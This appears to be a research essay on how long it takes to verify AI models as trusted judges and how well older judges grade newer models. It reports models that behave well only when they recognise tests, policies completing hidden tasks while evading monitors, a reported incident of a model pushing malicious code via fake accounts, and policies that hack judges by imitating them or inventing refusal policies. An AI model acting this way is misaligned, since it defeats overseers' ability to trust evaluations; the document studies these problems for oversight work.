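More access did not settle every question either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much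 of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The review of Opus 4.6 was published three months after the model's release, and the misalignment review that covered Mythos 5 a little over four months after that model's release. Verification time, *V*, starts earlier, at the end of training. METR received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so adding a month gives a rough *V* of four to five and a half months. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about two and a half months apart. If it verified every model in parallel at this speed, its newest trusted judge would be two or three releases behind each new policy when that policy appeared, or 5 to 7.5 months older.

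The dates in this estimate are documented, but using the time between them as a verification time is only illustrative. Reviewers might work faster if a developer were waiting for their answer. But neither review established that a model could be trusted as a judge, and doing so might take much longer. At least one other review was faster. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

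Review schedules can add to the delay. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of single models at release. If such assessments were held every six months, a new model would wait three months on average for the next one to begin. This wait would raise the estimate of *V* above to between seven and eight and a half months. *V* would be shorter if verdicts carried over to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines a report in which Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

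### Why verification may get slower

A model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when the model can recognise them. Suppose a deceptive model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only one session in ten can then reveal the deception, so testers need ten times as many sessions as they would if the model recognised none. If it recognises 99%, they need a hundred times as many, and only about 41 sessions in an audit of 4,100 can reveal the deception. If it recognises every test, running more of them doesn't help.

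A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but it is often hard to find out whether recognition affected its behaviour. After the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated. A developer deciding whether to trust one of these models as a judge would need to know which explanation was right.

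Models may also adapt to the person they think they are dealing with. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce that changed only who seemed to be giving the tasks. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost an easy way to notice the problem.

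Saturated benchmarks cause a different delay. The inability argument depends on an upper limit on a model's ability, which testers get from tests the model fails. Once the model passes nearly every test, they have to build harder ones before they can set a limit again. In January, METR (2026) reported that its updated set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models couldn't complete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August risk report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

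Harder tests usually involve longer tasks. METR has found that agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to check. Testers often gauge a task's difficulty by having people attempt it first. A 200-hour task would occupy one person for five working weeks, and some who attempt it will fail. METR has also caught agents cheating in runs that looked successful, so someone has to examine the results before anyone relies on them.

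There may not be enough people to audit new models. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If few such teams exist, new models will have to wait to be audited.

In *Loss of Oversight*, the UK institute's full report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen. One of the most serious would be a move to models that reason entirely in their internal state, because testers would lose the written reasoning they now rely on. The institute's experts disagreed about how likely such a move is. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

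This is mostly expert judgement that *V* will grow, and it doesn't provide a rate. The documented testing windows don't show an increase. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, and the UK institute had three working days for Opus 4.6 six months later. Windows are likely to be short when launch dates set the schedule, so their length is probably a poor guide to how long a thorough verification would take. METR's reviews took longer for the July models than for Opus 4.6, but they covered different questions with different levels of access. It is reasonable to expect *V* to rise if methods stay the same, but nobody has measured by how much.

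### Validating a judge for one task

All of this assumes that a developer will eventually declare a model trusted. Perhaps none ever will, because proving that a model has no hidden goals in any situation takes a lot of work and may be impossible. A developer could more easily show that a model grades reliably and leave open whether it would be trustworthy in other roles. On this view, trusting a model always means being able to predict its behaviour in some setting, and a judge only has to be predictable when it is judging.

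For this kind of narrow validation, the developer might mix answers with known flaws into the judge's ordinary work and check whether the judge catches them. Some of these would be honeypots, cases that give a dishonest judge a tempting chance to misgrade, such as a transcript in which another AI model sabotages a task. The developer would also remove details that could help the judge tell planted cases from real ones or work out which model wrote an answer. If the judge graded the planted cases well, the developer would use it for that task only.

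Testing a model only as a judge has advantages over general verification. Grading requests are short and resemble one another, which makes realistic tests easier to produce. OpenAI's results suggest that a model has difficulty telling replayed conversations from real ones, and a developer could replay old grading requests in the same way. The developer also doesn't have to work out whether a wrong grade was deliberate, because deliberate and accidental errors both count against the judge. The testing might take days or weeks, so even the newest model could become a judge soon after its training ended, and the lag would almost disappear.

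Even a low rate of deliberate errors can do serious harm, because the errors need not be spread evenly. Suppose a judge grades 3,000 planted cases with no suspicious grades. If the cases are representative and the judge can't recognise them, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such grades is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 100 bad grades in a job of 100,000. Spread at random through a training run, they would do less damage than the judge's honest mistakes, but if they fall on the 100 transcripts in which the policy sabotaged its work, they will hide all of the sabotage from the developer.

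The developer can also only plant flaws it already knows about. An honest judge that handles these well will probably do reasonably well on slightly harder ones, but a dishonest judge could grade perfectly wherever someone might know the answer and misgrade where nobody does. A milder reason for caution is that the judges in Gupta and colleagues' experiment became more lenient after one added sentence about the consequences of their scores. A validation that never mentioned consequences would have missed this. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence at all.

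Narrow validation looks adequate when a developer needs many grades, no single grade matters much, and people can check a random sample. This probably covers most benchmark scoring and much of training. The developer would still have to repeat the validation for each new policy, because a stronger policy makes different mistakes and the judge's accuracy on the old ones may not carry over. Narrow validation is much weaker support for decisions that depend on a few grades, such as whether a transcript shows sabotage or whether a model is safe to release. For those decisions, the developer would still need evidence that takes longer to gather, and so would have to use an older judge.

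## How accurately older judges grade newer models

A developer that needs trustworthy grades for an important decision may have to use a judge at least five months older than the model it grades. An older judge will probably make more mistakes, but how many more depends on the cause. The judge may have learned to grade from examples that no longer resemble the newer model's answers, or it may be less capable than a newer judge.

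The experiments below measure these losses for policies that were not trained against the judge. Such training would probably lead a policy to fool the judge more often.

### Judges trained on older answers

Developers often give a model extra training to make it a better judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a judge grades answers from models newer than those whose answers it was trained on. They divided nine open-weight models into a weaker group, which solved 17–26% of the olympiad-style maths problems in the DeepScaleR dataset, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. The stronger models were about four months newer on average, and most were larger.

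In each test, the judge saw a question and two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. To get credit, the judge had to pick the correct answer twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate correct verdicts and explanations, here written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the judge a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same pair of answers and trains it to prefer the correct one. The third method combines the two. They trained two versions of each judge, one on the weaker models' answers and one on the stronger models' answers. The table gives the judges' accuracy on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the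 training data.

| Base model | Training method | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older answers, tested on newer | Trained on newer answers, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Supervised | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
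| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Supervised | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on older models' answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when they graded newer models' answers. The base models, which had no training as judges, lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, and the average loss was about 3.5 points for both groups. The trained judges' loss therefore doesn't by itself show that their training was out of date. The questions were the same, so the newer answers must have been harder to grade, presumably because their mistakes were less obvious.

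Judges trained on newer models' answers beat judges trained on older models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points when grading newer models, or about 4 points on average. This comparison isolates the effect of outdated training because both versions of a judge grade the same answers and share a base model, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gain.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 subjects, for which Singh and colleagues trained two of the three base models. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points when the judges moved to newer answers, and training on newer answers raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points. The researchers suggest that outdated training matters more for reasoning tasks than for knowledge tasks.

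Training an old judge further is cheaper than training a new one, but it recovered much less accuracy. Singh and colleagues took DPO judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. They conclude that this largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their raw accuracies don't support that. On newer answers, the Ministral judge scored 54.9% before the update and 54.8% after it, compared with 59.2% after full retraining. The Mistral judge gained 0.7 points from the update, compared with 4.4 from full retraining, and the Llama judge gained 3.3, compared with 7.0.

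Retraining a trusted judge changes it, so the developer might have to verify it again. But the developer would not need to keep the old version to grade old models. When grading older models' answers, judges trained on newer models' answers scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older answers.

Unfamiliar questions can lower a judge's accuracy more than unfamiliar answers do. The Mistral judge trained with both methods on newer answers scored 81.3% when it graded new answers to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on questions it had never seen. Developers tend to test stronger models on harder benchmarks, so an older judge will probably have to grade new answers to new questions.

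### The effect of a weaker base model

The shelf-life experiment can also be used to roughly compare the effects of outdated training and lower general ability, because Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B trained on answers from the same models. Mistral-24B, which is three times as large and came out three months later, beat Ministral-8B on newer answers by 3.8 to 10.6 points when both had up-to-date training.

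In this comparison, a judge's ability mattered more than how recent its training examples were. With the combined method, Mistral-24B scored 65.2% on newer answers after training on older ones, while Ministral-8B scored 60.9% after training on newer ones. Mistral-24B also scored higher with each of the other two methods.

A developer choosing between a small new judge and a larger old one might therefore do better with the old one. But the two models differ mainly in size, and both are far below the frontier, so we can't use their scores to estimate how much less accurate a company's flagship model is as a judge than the one it releases a few months later.

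### How the cost depends on the task

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of ability across a wider range of models. Fourteen language models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, played games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer. The overseer corresponds to the judge, and its opponent to the policy. Each model has two Elo ratings in each game, one for each role. The judge wins half the time at equal ratings, 24% of the time if the policy is 200 points ahead, and 9% if it is 400 points ahead.

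These ratings measure skill at one game, and a gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in game skill. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They propose that skill at a game follows a curve with two plateaus. Below a certain level of general ability, a model plays badly, and slightly more ability doesn't help. Above a higher level, it plays as well as the game allows. Between the two levels, its game rating rises linearly with general ability.

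The first test was a simple counting game in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The game has a known optimal strategy. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose through the middle of the range, and levelled off once models had found the strategy.

If grading follows the same pattern, using an older judge doesn't reduce accuracy on tasks that old and new judges both grade perfectly, or on tasks that neither can grade. For example, a model that could compare two formulas perfectly a year ago can still judge perfectly whether they match.

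Between the plateaus, the cost depends on how steeply the judge's skill rises with general ability. Suppose the judge is *Δ* points behind the policy in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth *m* points of skill at judging the task. The policy's lead over the judge is then

*D* = *D*₀ + *mΔ*

where *D*₀ is the lead it would have over a judge of equal general ability. The accuracy cost comes entirely from the second term, since *D*₀ would remain even if the developer had an honest judge as strong as the policy.

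Suppose a judge as capable as the policy would be 200 points ahead of it, so that *D*₀ is −200 and the judge wins 76% of the time. The table shows what happens when the judge is 200 points behind in general ability, for three invented values of *m*.

| Skill gained per point of general ability (*m*) | Older judge's win rate | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 64% | 12 points |
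| 1 | 50% | 26 points |

The same formula converts a lag in months into a loss of accuracy. Suppose the best models gain 10 points of general ability a month, another invented figure. The rough estimate based on METR's reviews made the newest trusted judge 5 to 7.5 months older than the policy, so it would be 50 to 75 points behind. With *m* = 1 and the same starting point, the judge would win 67–70% of the time instead of 76%, lowering its accuracy by about 6 to 9 percentage points.

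Engels and colleagues then measured how ratings change with general ability in four games that resemble oversight.

| Game | What the judge has to do | Judge's rating as ability rises | Policy's rating as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | Rises | Roughly constant |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation of an AI company | Rises | Mostly constant |
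| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly working against the group | Rises faster than the policy's | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden behaviour | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |

In Debate, a more capable judge is more accurate, so a developer loses accuracy by using an older one. More capable debaters are not harder to judge, so a judge kept for years would stay about as accurate, while the accuracy available from a newer judge would rise.

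Backdoor Code shows nearly the opposite pattern. An older judge is almost as accurate as a newer one, but stronger policies beat both more often. A developer would see detection rates fall as its policies improved, and switching to a newer judge would do little to restore them.

The steep rise in Backdoor Code came from stronger models more often writing programs that passed the original tests and misbehaved on one chosen input. To win, a model also had to escape detection, and once a program met the first two conditions, the judge was no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it. Even the strongest models did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest judges.

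The Debate experiment follows a design from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem. According to Engels and colleagues, that study and others found that interacting with a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy. The earlier work tested only a few models, so it could not show how accuracy changes across a wide range of ability.

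These results have limits. The general ratings of the fourteen models span only 274 points, so any estimate for a general gap of 400 would be an extrapolation. Debate used 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset neither side's rating changed much with ability. A debate judge that guesses is right half the time, so its accuracy would not fall to 9% however far behind it was. The policies deceived because they were prompted to, and the programs in Backdoor Code were simpler than real attacks. The different patterns are still good evidence that no single figure for lost accuracy applies to all kinds of grading.

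### Detecting hidden work by a stronger policy

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tests judges on software work. A policy received one of six ordinary tasks, such as a machine learning exercise, and one of nine hidden tasks, which it had to complete without alerting the judge. The judge read the description of the ordinary task and a transcript of the work, then estimated the probability that the policy was also doing something else.

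For each pair of models, METR set the judge's cut-off so that it flagged 5% of the transcripts in which the policy had no hidden task. This gave strict and lenient judges the same false-alarm rate, so METR could compare how much hidden work each caught.

METR compares models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When judges could not see the policy's reasoning, the share of runs in which the policy completed the hidden task without detection rose with the ratio of the policy's time horizon to the judge's. As METR had reported in late 2025, models with longer time horizons are better judges and also better at avoiding detection, so a newer policy graded by an older judge benefits from both its own skill at avoiding detection and the judge's weaker ability to detect it.

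If time horizons double every *d* months, a lag of *L* months makes this ratio 2^(*L*/*d*). With the seven-month doubling time in the trend Bova used, a six-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8, and an 18-month lag gives 5.9. The ratio stays constant as long as the lag and the doubling time do. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months instead, a six-month lag would give a ratio of 3.3.

METR's results are too noisy to predict a detection rate reliably from a ratio. Only about six transcripts determined each cut-off, and the widest uncertainty ranges spanned about 50 percentage points. The policies also had no training in hiding their work, and most acted very suspiciously. Judges might do worse against a consistently careful policy.

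Some of the older judges' failures had little to do with judgement. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of the transcripts because they were too long, and METR counted each as a case where the judge found nothing suspicious. Splitting long transcripts into parts might prevent many of these failures. In other cases, judges noticed the unrelated behaviour but decided it was probably part of the assigned task. Clearer instructions might help, although METR has not tested this.

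Whether a judge can read a model's reasoning may matter as much as how capable the judge is. On average, judges caught 52% of GPT-5's successful attempts when they saw only its actions, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, access to reasoning raised the figure only from 72% to 78%, possibly because the judges saw summaries instead of the full text. In Anthropic's more recent test of Mythos 5.1 against Opus 4.8, the model being judged also escaped detection more often when the judge could not read its reasoning.

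A developer might partly make up for the lag by giving an older judge more information. METR hopes to measure how much weaker a judge can safely be than the model it grades, which would also show how much money developers could save by using smaller judges.

### When a half-year lag does little harm

Older judges can be accurate when comparing whole models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment that used judges from one half-year to estimate the ability of models released in the next. The judge read two correct solutions to the same task, written by different models, and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The researchers compared each new model with seven or eight older models of known ability, using up to 100 tasks in each of four subjects. They combined the verdicts into one estimate per subject and checked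 it against the new model's results on harder tasks that the judge had not seen.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, estimates of ability based on older judges' grades had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the researchers' ability scale. Assuming that each new model was as capable as the average older one gave an error of 1.37. Switching judges among the three strongest models from the previous half-year typically changed the error by 0.30, which was small compared with the typical improvement of 1.09 over that assumption.

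The error also did not grow measurably when a new model was further ahead of the strongest older one. In coding, the method beat the simple assumption for all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge could not see the models' reasoning.

A judge's errors matter less when comparing two models than in most grading, because the result depends on many verdicts. If a judge picks the more capable model only 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 100 verdicts will favour that model about 97% of the time. The same judge would be nearly useless for deciding whether one particular answer was acceptable.

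In practice, a judge's errors are not fully independent. In mathematics in early 2026, adding more tasks made the estimates worse, which suggests that the judge had a consistent bias that more verdicts could not correct.

Judges were also much more accurate when they compared two solutions side by side. When they rated one solution at a time from 1 to 10, the error rose from 0.26 to 1.01, not much better than the simple assumption. In one physics example, the judge gave both models a 6 when it rated their solutions separately, but it correctly identified the more capable model when it saw both solutions together, whichever came first.

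That example also shows how a judge can rank models correctly without checking their work properly. The judge preferred the stronger model's answer because it included a full derivation. The derivation contained a false statement about the sum of two squares, which the judge didn't mention in any of its verdicts. Missing the mistake did no harm in this experiment because every solution reached the correct final answer, but a judge grading proofs would have to catch it.

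The models in this experiment were trying to solve the tasks, and nobody had told them to mislead the judge. In METR's tests and in the games, the policy was trying to keep the judge from noticing something. The small loss from a half-year lag is therefore encouraging for benchmark comparisons, but it is weak evidence of whether an older judge would catch sabotage.

Larger lags caused larger errors even in this favourable setting. For science tasks in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with judges and comparison models from late 2025, and 0.47 with those from early 2025. Simply assuming that the new models were as capable as the average model from late 2025 gave an error of 0.45, so the year-old judges and comparison models did no better than this guess. With judges and comparison models from 2023, the error was 10.39.

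The judges' age may not be the main cause of the errors, because the comparison models became older at the same time. When the researchers used judges to estimate the ability of models older than the judges, errors also grew with the age gap. If the judges' weakness were the only problem, older models should have been easier to grade. Part of the difficulty seems to be that judges and comparison models from one period are a poor guide to models from another.

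Even a half-year lag can be too long when the newer models work differently. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, became common in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models in the experiment, with a mean squared error of 6.20. Removing the reasoning text before judging reduced the error only to 3.37. The same judges had an error of 0.24 on three ordinary models from early 2025, so a developer that had checked them only on familiar kinds of model would not have noticed the problem.

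## What happens when a model is trained against an older judge

A judge's mistakes can do more harm in training than in an evaluation. If some wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones, the policy learns to write more of them, and the judge then has to grade more of the answers it is worst at grading. An error rate measured before training can therefore greatly understate the judge's error rate on later answers. This is judge hacking, in which the policy learns to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the task. It can happen without any intent to deceive if the judge consistently rewards certain kinds of wrong answers.

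### One step of training

Several of the experiments below use a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A typical step works like this:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a problem.
2. The judge reads each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
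4. The program adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but the judge accepts one by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get −0.35, the same values as if the accepted answer were correct. If the judge accepts four of the eight, each accepted answer gets only 0.94. A single mistake therefore has the most influence on hard problems, where the policy rarely produces a correct answer.

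A mistake affects training only if the policy makes it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies the rates at which these two things happen to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A mistake that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time produces about three undeserved rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and gets past the judge 90% of the time produces about two.

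To test this, Lyu and colleagues taught a small policy to give occasional worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and trained it against seven judges. The policy came to exploit such answers in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first type it exploited had the highest product of the two rates, but it was the type the judge accepted most often in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. When the researchers did not teach the policy these worthless answers, it produced them too rarely for exploitation to begin within 300 steps.

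### Improvement followed by decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy's real quality changes during this kind of training. Human grades were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a network that outputs a score, in place of human opinion. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The policies' true scores, those from the large model, rose at first and later fell, even as their scores from the smaller models kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher training reward means a lower true reward.

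For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and is back to zero at e^(*α*/*β*), about 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger reward models had about the same *α* but a smaller *β*, so policies trained on them peaked later and higher.

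In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall with more recent models. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and did not see the correct answers.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%, so it learned to solve more problems than its judge could. Its accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers instead gave a peak of 77.3%.

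During the decline, the policy claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments that imitated the judge. The imitation appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had an answer key, but a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training.

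### Wang's experiment

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether judge hacking depends on the gap between judge and policy or on the judge itself. Wang first trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Wang then trained each policy with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against a fixed judge, which saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

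Wang tested 12 policy–judge pairs, running each with two to four random seeds. To measure hacking, Wang took the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted and rescaled it so that 0% meant no change since the start of training and 100% meant the judge accepted every wrong answer. The fooled share in the table is the average of this measure over steps 101–150. The acceptance and accuracy figures are for 200 problems not used in training.

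| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
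| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | Not recorded | 61% → 47% | 98% |
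| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |

Acceptance rose in every pair where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pair. The 3B Qwen judge, for example, accepted 91% of the smaller policy's answers by step 150, up from 57%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Most of the wrong answers that were accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

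As a control, Wang trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so it might not have improved in 150 steps under any reward. Bad rewards probably still harmed it, because its accuracy fell to 9% or lower under the two weakest judges it trained with but stayed near 33% in the control.

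A developer watching only the training answers could have missed all this. Their accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. In the four of those 11 pairs that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the policy's random samples had become more like the answers it already considered most likely. The accuracy of those most likely answers had hardly changed.

### Does the gap or the judge cause the damage?

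In the gap account, hacking gets worse as the policy becomes more capable relative to the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem this way, and the Elo model that Engels and colleagues used for oversight games is based on the same idea. In the judge account, hacking depends on the judge's ability, however strong the policy is.

Wang compared pairs for which the two accounts predict different results. In one comparison, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy (2.40) than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy (1.49). The lead is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy at solving problems, on a log-odds scale. The 3B judge's fooled share reached 50% about 3.5 times sooner, after roughly 26 steps compared with 90, though it should have taken longer if a larger lead protects a judge. In a second comparison, also chosen in advance, the fooled share reached 50% after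 19 steps for the judge with the larger lead and 37 for the other.

The exact ratio depends on the threshold. With a fooled share of 30% as the cut-off, the 3B judge was fooled 2.6 times sooner.

Across all 12 pairs, the fooled share late in training correlated with the judge's initial AUC at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and with the judge's lead at −0.30 (the interval includes zero). This favours the judge account, but 12 pairs that share judges and policies are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor. Wang also could not show that AUC predicts how soon hacking starts.

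These results are hard to apply to trusted judges. The models were small, the judges did not reason before answering, and in 11 of the 12 pairs the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was the 0.6B Qwen3 judge, which Wang compared with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge on the same policy. The fooled share reached 30% after 18 steps with the smaller judge and 17 with the larger, and ended near 100% with both. The comparison shows no sign that a gap between judge and policy matters, but it is inconclusive because the smaller judge came from another model family and could solve about as many problems as the policy.

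Other researchers have kept the judge fixed and varied the size of the policy, which is a more direct test of the gap account. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by similar amounts, and that their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o mini at similar rates when it graded their medical answers.

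*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) provides contrary evidence. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but started to decline after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4B policy. The two smallest policies were still near their peaks when the recorded training ended. When the judge gave only a score, larger policies did better.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, and hacking became faster. This fits both accounts, because the change both reduced the judge's ability and widened the gap between judge and policy. Overall, the judge's ability clearly matters, but it is still uncertain how much the gap adds when the policy is far stronger than the judge, which is the most important case for trusted judging.

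A judge can be much stronger than the model it grades and still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8B Llama model trained against a 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on much stronger judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

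### Accuracy tests can miss a judge's weaknesses

AUC and accuracy don't fully measure how well a judge will hold up when a policy is trained against it. The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested included a specialised verifier, which was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, and the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs but the original model in only one. The verifier accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

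Training a judge on another model's answers may also be less useful than it appears. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), one of the few studies to check this, describes three judges built from the same 32B model. One was trained on the answers of the policy it would later reward, one on a weaker model's answers, and one on a stronger model's. All three became more accurate on test answers like those they had trained on. When the researchers used them as rewards, only the judge trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy further. An older judge will usually have learned to grade from an earlier model's answers, so good test scores may overstate its value in training.

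### What each account implies for a projection

If the gap account is right, a constant capability gap causes roughly constant damage, and the formula *gV* from the parallel-verification case applies directly. If the judge account is right, each new trusted judge is harder to fool on the same tasks than the last, so the damage falls over time even if the lag stays constant.

The accounts can predict opposite effects from faster progress. Suppose growth doubles from 1 to 2 capability points a month while verification still takes six months. The gap widens from 6 points to 12, so the gap account predicts more hacking than before. But a year after the change, the newest trusted judge is 12 points stronger than the best model was on the day growth doubled, compared with 6 points at the old rate, so the judge account predicts less hacking.

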